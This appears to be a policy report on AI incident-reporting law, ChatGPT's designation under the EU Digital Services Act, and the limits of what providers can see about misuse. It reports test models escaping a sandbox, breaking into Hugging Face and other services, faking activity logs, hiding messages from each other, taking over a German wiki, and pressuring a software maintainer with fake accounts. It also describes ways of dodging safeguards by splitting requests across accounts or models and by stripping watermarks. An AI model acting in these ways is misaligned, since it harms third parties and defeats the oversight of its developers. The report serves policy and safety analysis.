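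The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, and a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI never intended to release and has since deactivated. In its August technical report, OpenAI attributes much of the activity to the prototype and concludes that the safeguards in its products would have detected the attack as unsafe.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI then found that the models had also used accounts on four other services, and said on 28 July that it was notifying the services' owners directly.

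Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before these became public, according to Euronext. This contradicts the complaint by Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. Even if the officials are right, the public still depended on what the companies published.

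At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed a separate incident in which its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Fortune (2026) called this and OpenAI's disclosure "shocking AI safety failures".

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Whether the EU's reporting duty covers models still being tested is disputed. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* argues that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market, which the prototype never was. The Code supports a broader reading, since it requires signatories to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and its recitals include development before release in that lifecycle. But the Code is voluntary and can't extend the law. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's released models and only "in some cases" those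 it uses internally.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude that this incident was reportable but future ones may not be. The strongest argument for reporting is that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that Article 55 did not apply, even though the attack would have been just as serious for Hugging Face. A law that covers only released models would therefore miss some of the most capable models, which companies often test with safeguards switched off.

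The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats whether the AI Act covers escaped test models as an open question.

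Two other OpenAI incidents show how uneven reporting has been. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages to communicate with each other. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Two days later, the Commission said it had received an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission would not say when OpenAI had sent the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was on time. Nobody had shown any measurable harm, and the event did not clearly fit any of the Code's deadlines.

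A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

### Why California's law did not apply

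At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. KQED explains that the law covers only incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm and expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The second explanation is doubtful. SB 53 makes an exception for tests only in its fourth category, which covers a model deceiving its developer, and the exception applies only to tests "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The law's definition of an incident also doesn't require the model to have been released. The attack fell outside the other three categories because it caused no known injury and no damage on the scale the law requires.

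It is less clear whether the incident fell into the fourth category. Later in August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the models' behaviour. Mission Local reports that, according to METR, the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like deception against the developer. Even so, SB 53 would have required a report only if the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the law gives no method for measuring that increase. The official spoke before the investigation was published, but the office also told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

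On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if nobody was injured. It might not cover the German wiki incident, where the agents do not appear to have obtained anything confidential. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

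### Claude Mythos 5 and the software project

In the other July case, the UK's AISI was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity task, with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic, in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

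AISI then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although when asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over fully to real use.

Probably no one was legally required to report this incident under any of the four sets of rules. The EU's duties fall on Anthropic as the provider, not on AISI as the tester, and they apply only when there is serious harm or at least a serious breach. For California's rule on deception to apply, the model would have had to deceive Anthropic, but it deceived the project's maintainer. New York's law was not yet in force.

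The case also shows a practical problem with requiring only the provider to report. AISI chose the test conditions and held the records, so Anthropic depended on AISI for much of the evidence. A simple remedy would be to require outside testers to tell the provider and the affected third party about incidents promptly, and to let either the tester or the provider file the official report. California already accepts reports from members of the public, but it doesn't require them.

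### What near-miss reports add

The attack on the software project probably counts as a near miss, because people who installed the software might have been harmed if the maintainer had accepted the malicious code.

Under the Code, a provider may have to update its Model Report or review its safety framework after a near miss, and its report on a serious incident should include any related near misses. But a provider doesn't have to file an incident report for a near miss alone, so it could have dozens in a year and the AI Office might learn of them only through a later Model Report.

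Near misses are useful partly because they can reveal a weakness before it causes harm. OpenAI's technical report describes two warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. In May, its agents began communicating in unexpected ways through a piece of internal software, and in early July they compromised that software and caused an outage. The models later escaped through a separate flaw in it. A reporting rule might have led someone to examine the software more closely in May. This is easier to see in hindsight, though, and OpenAI hasn't said how many other strange events led to nothing.

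The outside investigation couldn't settle the question. OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

Near misses also make it easier to measure progress. If a provider has two serious incidents one year and one the next, the fall could easily be due to chance. A fall in near misses from 100 to 50 would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But staff might have stopped reporting them, so the provider would also need to check a sample of its logs.

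The main disadvantage is the number of reports. If every refused request for malware counted as a near miss, the AI Office would receive thousands of reports about safeguards that had worked. A narrower rule could cover only cases where a model got past at least one safeguard and reached a system it was not allowed to use. The wiki and Hugging Face incidents would qualify, and the software project incident probably would too, even without proof of harm. In September, OpenAI said it was "past time" for standards on sharing such incidents and promised a framework within weeks (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*).

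### What public incident databases miss

Official reports go to one authority, but anyone can use public databases to compare cases across companies and countries. Comparing cases can reveal similar failures in several companies' products, even when each company believes its own case is unique. One such database is the AI Incidents Monitor, which collects cases mainly from news reports. It belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The European Commission wants its own approach to incident reporting to be compatible with the OECD's.

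A database built from news reports can include only incidents that journalists find out about. The German wiki incident took place in the spring but did not become widely known until September, so a count made in June would have missed it. In July, KQED wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed models escaping from tests, and warned that silence from other companies didn't mean they had no such incidents. Meta disclosed one soon afterwards.

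Public incident databases can make open companies look more dangerous than secretive ones. If one company has 10 incidents and publishes eight, while another has 40 and publishes four, a database will show twice as many for the first. Press coverage also favours dramatic cases. Journalists will report that a model broke into another company, but may never report that a chatbot gave thousands of people slightly wrong dosage advice. These databases can therefore show that a type of failure happens, but not how often or which provider is safest.

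Official reports could help correct this bias if authorities published the number and type of incidents without confidential details. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that nobody had comprehensively analysed which design choices suit which circumstances, so regulators have little evidence about how much to publish. In California, the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and companies' trade secrets may be removed even from the versions lawmakers see, according to CalMatters (2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a report on the critical safety incidents reported to it. If the office keeps its current reading of the law, that report will not have to include events like the attack on Hugging Face.

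## What happens when a chatbot is placed under the platform law?

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, making it the first AI chatbot to receive this status. From January 2027, OpenAI will therefore have to assess and reduce ChatGPT's systemic risks, pay for a yearly audit and answer researchers' requests for data. The designation clearly covers ChatGPT's web search, but it is uncertain how far the duties extend to the rest of the chatbot.

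### The designation and the user figures

ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox had each declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* gives 57.2 million for Reddit and about 46.6 million for Roblox. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for the six months to 31 March 2026. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer figure. All of OpenAI's figures include only people who used ChatGPT's search features.

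| Six months ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

OpenAI published the first of these figures in October 2025, and the Commission took more than ten months to act on it. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, wrote in February 2026 that the Commission aimed to finish its assessment by the end of March. *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that the assessment was still under way in late April. The number of users has grown by more than half since the first figure. The added duties start in another four months, so more than 14 months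 will have passed between that figure and OpenAI's first risk assessment.

The Commission's notice gives January 2027 as the deadline, but some press reports, such as Stanciuc's (2026) *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gave the end of November, only three months after the designation. Unlike Amazon and Zalando, OpenAI does not appear to have challenged its designation in court by early December.

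### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites", accepts queries on any subject, and returns results in any format that contains information about what the user asked for.

With web search, ChatGPT easily meets the last three conditions. Users can ask it about anything, and it can look for relevant pages and write an answer with links to them. Some websites block it, but Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that the words "in principle" allow for this. They note that even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. The words "any format" cover a written summary as well as a list of links. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) relies on the same wording. The media law researcher Mast (2026) does too in *Neue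 EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, and calls the designation defensible.

The first condition is harder to meet. An intermediary handles information that comes from other people. The DSA names three kinds of intermediary, which transmit information, store it briefly to speed up transmission, or host it for users, but it doesn't specify which kind a search engine is. In *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025), the law professor Joan Barata said that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the three kinds. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Marco Bassini of Tilburg University says that the law assumes an intermediary is essentially neutral towards the content, while a chatbot appears to create most of its own output.

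Hacker and colleagues had likewise objected that the model writes the text. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that the user writes the prompt. They argue that ChatGPT is a host because it stores prompts so that people can return to their conversations, just as a search engine is a host because it keeps search histories. This stretches the idea of storing information "at the request of" a user, since most people who type a question want an answer and give little thought to storage. But the same difficulty arises with Google Search, which the DSA was plainly meant to cover, so it is a weak reason for excluding ChatGPT alone.

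### Answers drawn only from training

Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT searched the web for 46% of prompts, which would leave more than half answered from what the model learned in training. They argue that these answers should count as search too. Training compresses much of the internet into the model's parameters, and some research suggests that models retrieve many facts from them in a fairly regular way. The purpose is also the same for users, who ask a question and receive information in both cases.

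Lorente and Gardhouse's case is weakest for a model that answers from its parameters, because it doesn't search any websites when it answers. The DSA's definition of a search engine's active users also refers to indexed information, and a model has no index in the ordinary sense. They acknowledge this problem but consider such a reading too formal. They also rely on a recital of the AI Act under which chatbots can provide search engines, but the chatbot described there searches the web. Under their broader reading, even a model running offline on a laptop would seem to count as something like a search engine.

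However, applying the law only when ChatGPT searches would be awkward, because the model, not the user, usually triggers the search. Someone who asks two questions about the same medicine could get one answer from the web and the other from the model's training, without noticing the difference.

### Custom GPTs and the case for a hybrid

Paying users can create custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with added instructions and documents, and publish them in ChatGPT, where any registered user can find them. This feature resembles an online platform, which the DSA defines as a host that stores information and makes it available to the public at a user's request. A private conversation doesn't meet that definition. According to Lorente and Gardhouse, a conversation shared through a link doesn't either, because other users can't find it by searching or browsing.

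They therefore propose treating ChatGPT as a hybrid of a search engine and a platform, and want OpenAI to assess the risks of both. The Commission also called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), but it meant that the service both talks with people and searches the web, and it designated ChatGPT only as a search engine.

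Online platforms and search engines have different duties. Article 28, for example, requires online platforms to protect minors but doesn't apply to search engines. OpenAI must still consider minors in its risk assessment. For ChatGPT to also be designated a very large platform, its platform features would need 45 million users. Lorente and Gardhouse note that the number of people who use custom GPTs is unknown.

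### Does the designation cover the whole chatbot?

Before the designation, Barata objected that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in a strict sense. Helping someone write a cover letter, for instance, is not. He also wanted to separate tools that help people search from those that deliver elaborate answers, even if the answers start from a search. The words "any format" count against that second distinction, but his main point still holds. Bassini similarly notes that the Commission based its decision on the number of people using ChatGPT's search but designated "ChatGPT", so it is unclear whether the duties cover only the search features or the whole service.

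Article 34 requires a provider to assess risks from its service and its "related systems". In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the chat function may be one of these systems. If so, OpenAI would have to assess it whether or not it is a search engine. In October 2025, the Commission had similarly told Jahangir's publication that a language model could come under the DSA if it was part of a designated service.

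Vermeulen and Lemoine also mention a precedent that could be used against their argument. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not for its messaging service. If it treated ChatGPT's conversations the same way, many uses of the chatbot would escape assessment. But the comparison is imperfect, because people write Snapchat's messages to each other, while OpenAI's models write ChatGPT's answers whether or not they search.

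Even if the "related system" argument fails, Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI must examine how the model's design, from its training data to the way it ranks sources, affects search. Such a review would help with false or one-sided answers, but it might not cover a conversation in which a lonely teenager asks the chatbot for comfort rather than information.

### One risk from each group

The DSA's four groups of systemic risk were written mainly for services that spread other people's content. They can still be applied to ChatGPT, although some fit better than others.

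One risk involving illegal content is that ChatGPT helps someone buy a prohibited weapon by finding a seller on the web. Lorente and Gardhouse note that ChatGPT has no followers or reposts to spread such an answer, but it can produce a new one for each person who asks. The number of people who see a particular answer would therefore be a poor measure of this risk. OpenAI would need to measure how often ChatGPT gives this kind of help, including to users who try to get around its safeguards.

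Fundamental rights include media pluralism, which could suffer if people read ChatGPT's summary of the news and never visit the newspaper. Verfassungsblog cites research by the company TollBit that found click-through rates from AI chatbots were 95.7% lower than from traditional search. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, warn that publishers who lose their visitors may stop producing the material that chatbots rely on. However, Lorente and Gardhouse cite figures showing that ChatGPT sent people to news websites 25 million times between January and May 2025, up from 1 million a year earlier. To judge the net effect, OpenAI would need to know how many of these people would have reached the same websites without ChatGPT.

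The third group includes elections. ChatGPT could steer voters towards particular parties when they ask for advice, which researchers can test from outside.

The fourth group includes serious harm to mental and physical well-being. Lorente and Gardhouse describe a case from a New York Times investigation in which ChatGPT reinforced a vulnerable user's delusions and encouraged him to stop his prescribed medication and take more ketamine. A conversation like this can happen without a web search, so OpenAI's duty to assess this risk may depend on whether the chat function is a "related system".

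Lemoine told Jahangir that having to reassess these risks before launching a critical feature could delay new features in Europe. But OpenAI may not recognise which changes are critical. Its sycophantic update to GPT-4o looked like a routine improvement until people used it, so a similar update might not lead to a new assessment.

Two further duties depend on how ChatGPT develops. A few weeks before the designation, OpenAI announced that companies would be able to advertise in ChatGPT across Europe, so it will have to keep a public archive of these adverts and assess the risks of its advertising system. The other duty is to offer recommendations without profiling, but Bassini asks when a chatbot contains a recommender system. If the term covers answers tailored to a person's past conversations, OpenAI might have to offer a version of ChatGPT that doesn't use those conversations.

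### Who could check OpenAI's assessment?

OpenAI has the best evidence because it holds the conversations. To assess the risk to an election, it could record how often people in each country ask whom to vote for, how often ChatGPT searches before answering, and which sources it uses. It could also show two random groups of users different versions of an answer and compare how many in each group go on to an official election website. Mast notes that chatbot developers already test their services under laboratory conditions, but he also wants them to examine how people in the EU use those services.

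An auditor could inspect these records and run its own questions through the service. It should also check whether OpenAI left anything out, for instance by sampling only conversations in which ChatGPT searched. A useful audit would test whether ChatGPT's safeguards change the answers people receive.

Outside researchers can question ChatGPT without anyone's permission, but they see only the answers to their own questions. The DSA also gives them access to the service's public data, which is less useful for a chatbot than for a social network because most conversations are private. To get other data, they can apply through Ireland's media regulator, since OpenAI's EU company is Irish. They might request the number of election questions in each language, or the websites that ChatGPT cites most often. The organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using this procedure to study whether Google's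 AI summaries take visitors away from news websites.

It is less clear whether researchers could obtain a model's training data or weights. Natali Helberger, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, told Jahangir that the duty might cover them if researchers needed them to identify a systemic risk or judge a safeguard. OpenAI would probably object that sharing them would expose trade secrets.

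The public may have to wait until April 2028 to read OpenAI's first assessment, if the audit report arrives a year after it.

### A test of voting advice

The Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots' voting advice before the general election of 29 October 2025. According to Euronews (2025), it gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for advice. It then compared the chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online tools that match people's views to parties.

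Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in over 56% of cases. One chatbot did so in more than 80% of cases. DutchNews.nl (2025) gives the two parties' separate shares as 30% and 25%, which add up to slightly less than the authority's total, and reports that several other parties hardly appeared.

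Every party had the same number of profiles, so if the test covered all 15 parties elected in 2023, a perfect adviser would have put these two first in about 13% of cases. The chatbots did so more than four times as often. A bias of this size would be hard to see in individual conversations, since a left-wing voter who receives a left-wing recommendation has no obvious reason to complain.

The test doesn't show how many votes the chatbots changed. The combined figure doesn't show ChatGPT's results separately, and real voters may describe their views less neatly than a prepared profile does. Still, a survey in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) suggests that some people would use chatbots this way. In the survey, 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

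Outside testers also can't easily explain the behaviour they find. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) examines when ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini refuse questions about elections, using ten languages and two elections in 2024. The researchers repeated each question several times, because chatbots' answers vary, and changed one detail at a time, such as replacing "EU election" with "US election". They found major inconsistencies between languages. But companies don't disclose how they decide what to block, so the researchers had to infer the rules from the refusals. From January, a researcher who finds a similar pattern in ChatGPT can request internal data to investigate the cause.

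### What the designation leaves out

The designation applies to ChatGPT as a service, but OpenAI also sells its models to other businesses. If a tutoring company builds its own chatbot on the same model, the pupils who use it aren't included in OpenAI's published count, which covers only ChatGPT search. The tutoring chatbot could give the same biased voting advice without appearing in OpenAI's assessment. The AI Act's duties still apply to the underlying model if it has systemic risk, but they don't require a yearly assessment of how each product affects elections.

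How the DSA applies to rival chatbots depends on where people use them. Grok is part of X, a designated platform, and is already under investigation under the DSA, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Copilot's answers in Bing belong to a designated search engine. A standalone chatbot is not part of a larger designated service, and none besides ChatGPT appears to have been designated by early December. Mast expects others with similar search functions to be designated once they have enough users.

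Until then, the way users are counted could favour chatbots that rarely search. Suppose a rival has 80 million monthly users in the EU, but only half ever receive an answer based on a web search. If only those people count, the service has 40 million users and stays below the threshold. Its provider could keep it there by making the model search less often, even if the answers became less accurate. Verfassungsblog cites an estimate that complying with the DSA can cost a large platform €260 million a year, so the provider could have a strong incentive to do this. Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses a chatbot with search, because the model decides when to search. This would remove the incentive, but it would also count people who never see a search result.

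## What can the provider of a general-purpose model not observe?

The provider of a general-purpose model can rarely observe what people do with the model's answers or whom they harm. How much of users' conversations it can see depends on how it releases the model. In its own app, it can record every message and link each one to an account, but if it publishes the weights, it may see nothing. Some misuse stays hidden even from a provider that keeps every conversation, because criminals can spread the work over several accounts or several companies' models.

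### Visibility under each form of release

| Form of release | Inputs and outputs | Identity of the user | Final use | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | Both visible | An account, perhaps in a false name | Sometimes clear from the conversation | Rarely visible |
| Interface for developers (API) | Both usually visible for up to 30 days | The business customer, seldom its users | Partly visible | Rarely visible |
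| Resale through a cloud company | Usually visible only to the cloud company | Usually known only to the cloud company | Seldom visible | Rarely visible |
| Contract without data retention | Both open to automated checks only | The business customer | Seldom visible | Rarely visible |
| Downloadable weights | Neither visible | Unknown | Known only from public evidence | Known only from public evidence |

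Even in its own app, a provider doesn't keep everything. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, then normally erases them within 30 days. It may keep temporary chats, which don't appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic also erases deleted chats within 30 days, except those its systems flag as breaking the rules. It can keep flagged chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. A scammer whose chats haven't been flagged can therefore destroy the evidence within a month by deleting them.

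By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. But a tutoring company with 3 million pupils might appear to the model's provider as a single account, and the provider would have to guess from the text which messages came from the same child.

Cloud companies that resell models often hold the records themselves, and their terms differ. *Data retention*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, covers Claude Fable 5 and its successors, which are among Anthropic's most capable models. It states that AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review them, but doesn't share them with Anthropic. As recently as June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that Amazon's customers had to let Anthropic receive the data. For most OpenAI models,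 AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

Microsoft doesn't make prompts or answers available to OpenAI when it sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Microsoft's systems check for recurring abuse, and its staff may read a sample. Google Cloud logs all prompts and answers for the Claude Fable models and several GPT models for up to 30 days. It also tells customers that they must share their Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the data there, but a customer would find it hard to tell from them who can read its prompts.

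### Contracts without data retention

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. Classifiers can still check each exchange as it passes, but they can't compare it with earlier ones. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Checked separately, each attempt could look like an isolated failure.

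Anthropic therefore began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models on 9 June 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors didn't follow. In August, OpenAI instead announced a system that it said would let it keep offering zero retention. By September, Anthropic was offering eligible customers zero retention with Fable until its own alternative was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes this arrangement as temporary, and on Amazon's cloud it ends on 31 December 2026.

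In both companies' new systems, automated software looks for patterns over time in conversations that the customer stores or that the customer's encryption keys protect. The systems differ in who learns about a problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert but none of the text, while the customer gets the full alert. In Anthropic's system, the alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate.

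Anthropic's approach of alerting the customer should work well against someone using a stolen login, because the customer wants to stop the misuse. It is weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the alert goes to the suspect. OpenAI can act against such a customer, but it has to judge the account without reading any messages, and an innocent customer can show that it did nothing wrong only by choosing to share its data.

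Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, and it reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers if it needs to investigate severe risks.

### Weights that anyone can download

A model may still have a host after its weights are published. Stein and colleagues point out that businesses can run open-weight models on rented servers, where a cloud company processes the data. But when people run them on their own hardware, the developer learns of any harm the same way everyone else does, from the police, journalists or researchers.

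Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model (train it further on new examples), which can remove its safeguards. The developer's test results no longer apply to the modified copy, and safety updates from the developer don't reach it. According to Rao and colleagues, one participant in NIST's workshops warned that people can use fine-tuned models to generate child sexual abuse material and that many organisations don't monitor for this. Modified copies are easier to check when a company hosts them. Microsoft, for example, tests customers' fine-tuned versions for harmful answers, although it logs only whether each version is fit to deploy.

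### What a complete log leaves out

A provider that kept every conversation forever would still miss harm that happens outside those conversations. For example, a user who requests a polite letter asking a grandmother for money could be her grandson or an impostor, and the provider won't find out which unless someone tells it. Analysing more conversations helps only partly. Rao and colleagues note that even Anthropic's Clio can't definitively establish what a user intends.

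People can also split misuse into parts that look harmless. *Magnet* (2026) compared three ways of giving a model the parts of a harmful task: in one prompt, in successive messages of one conversation, and in separate sessions. On average, attacks succeeded least often in a single prompt, perhaps because the model could recognise the purpose from the parts together. Refusals became rarer as the parts were spread more widely. But splitting made little difference to some models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, so a provider can reduce the problem. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) similarly found that models gave more help with innocent-looking steps than with openly malicious requests.

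A user can evade a rule that applies to each account separately by splitting requests across several accounts. Suppose a provider investigates any account that makes 10 suspicious requests in a month. A user could make 60 such requests without triggering an investigation by sending six from each of 10 accounts. The provider might still link the accounts through a shared payment card or nearly identical prompts.

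A provider can't observe what a user does through accounts with a different company. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that someone can give the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a capable, well-protected model and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker one with few safeguards. In the experiments, such combinations produced hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than either model did alone. The more capable model never had to produce anything harmful, so better refusals from it would not have prevented the misuse.

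Real offenders also combine models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reports that offenders may use different models at different stages of an operation.

Agents create another gap because they act on systems that the provider doesn't control. If an agent fills in a form on a travel company's website, the provider may have a record of the form and the reply, but not of what the travel company did next. The travel company may not know that its visitor was an agent, or whose agent it was. Stein and colleagues want agents to carry identifiers that show which developer is accountable. Rao and colleagues report that these identifiers are not yet standardised, and that an identifier combined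 with times and details of an agent's activities could reveal who its user is. Without an identifier, the owner of an affected system may not know whom to contact. Outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki.

The UK's AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so even complete records may be less informative than they used to be.

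Slow changes in society are the hardest to find in any provider's logs. Suppose pupils in one country use five different chatbots for their homework. Each provider's records show good essays and satisfied users. If the pupils write worse three years later, the decline will appear in exam results, but nobody will know whether chatbots caused it without data on which pupils used them and how. Governments could collect usage figures by sector and region, as Stein and colleagues suggest, but companies may resist because these figures could show competitors where to find new customers.

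### A fraud that uses three models

In a hypothetical investment scam, a gang befriends strangers on a messaging app, introduces them to an invented financial adviser and persuades them to send money. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes real networks that used AI for scripts, impersonation, translation and keeping victims engaged. The hypothetical gang divides such tasks among three models.

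| Task | Model used | What the model's provider can see | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate friendly messages | A chatbot in its provider's own app | The messages and an account | Someone has a friend abroad |
| Create the adviser's portrait | An image model resold by a cloud company | Probably nothing | A marketing firm needs a picture |
| Write the requests for money | An open-weight model on the gang's computer | Nothing | None, but no company sees them |

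The gang contacts a woman in January, and she sends €20,000 in March and goes to the police in May. By then, the chatbot's provider has erased the January translations, because the gang deleted them each week and no classifier flagged them. The cloud company's 30-day log of the portrait has also expired. The developer of the model that wrote the only clearly fraudulent text never had a log.

Two other companies had better evidence than the model provider. The messaging company could see one account contacting hundreds of strangers, and the bank could see several customers making unusual payments to the same recipient. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation of a real scam operation in Cambodia began with a lead from WhatsApp.

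### Did this model cause the harm?

If the police recover the gang's messages, they may want to know whether a particular model was responsible for the harm. To show that it was, they need evidence that the output came from that model and that the harm would not have happened anyway.

A provider that still has its logs can search them to check whether its model produced a given text. Without logs, the provider can look at the writing style, but this is weak evidence because many models write alike and people edit what they receive. A developer may also have trained its model on another model's answers, which makes the two models' writing harder to tell apart.

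The second question is harder, because fraud existed long before chatbots. OpenAI found in 2025 that the offenders it banned were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. Suppose the gang defrauded 10 people a week before it used AI and 15 a week afterwards. If nothing else changed, AI accounts for five of the 15 weekly victims, but nobody can tell which five. If the chatbot's provider had refused to translate the messages, the gang might have used another company's chatbot. In that case, AI contributed to the harm, but the victims would have lost just as much without this particular model.

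A court deciding on compensation may need answers to both questions, but a provider does not need them to decide whether to investigate. The Code of Practice sensibly requires only a reasonable suspicion for reporting a serious incident.

### Watermarks, metadata and fingerprints

Three techniques can help to establish where an output came from, but none shows whether it caused harm.

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before the model picks each word, then favours one half too slightly for a reader to notice. A detector with the key counts the favoured words, which should make up about 50% of ordinary text.

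Suppose a 200-word message contains 140 favoured words, or 70%. Ordinary text would have that many less than one time in ten million. If someone then replaces half the words without knowing the key, the expected number of favoured words drops to 120. A detector that flags messages with at least 120 would wrongly flag about 0.3% of the messages people wrote themselves, or nearly 3,000 per million. Short texts are hard to classify even without editing. Nearly 6% of ordinary 20-word messages would contain at least 14 favoured words, which is also 70%.

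In their March 2026 review, Rao and colleagues cite research that found hostile users may easily remove watermarks from text. They also cite work that concludes watermarks and records of origin are too unreliable to ensure accountability when people use agents. People who run an open-weight model themselves may not need to remove the watermark, since they can often switch off the software that adds it.

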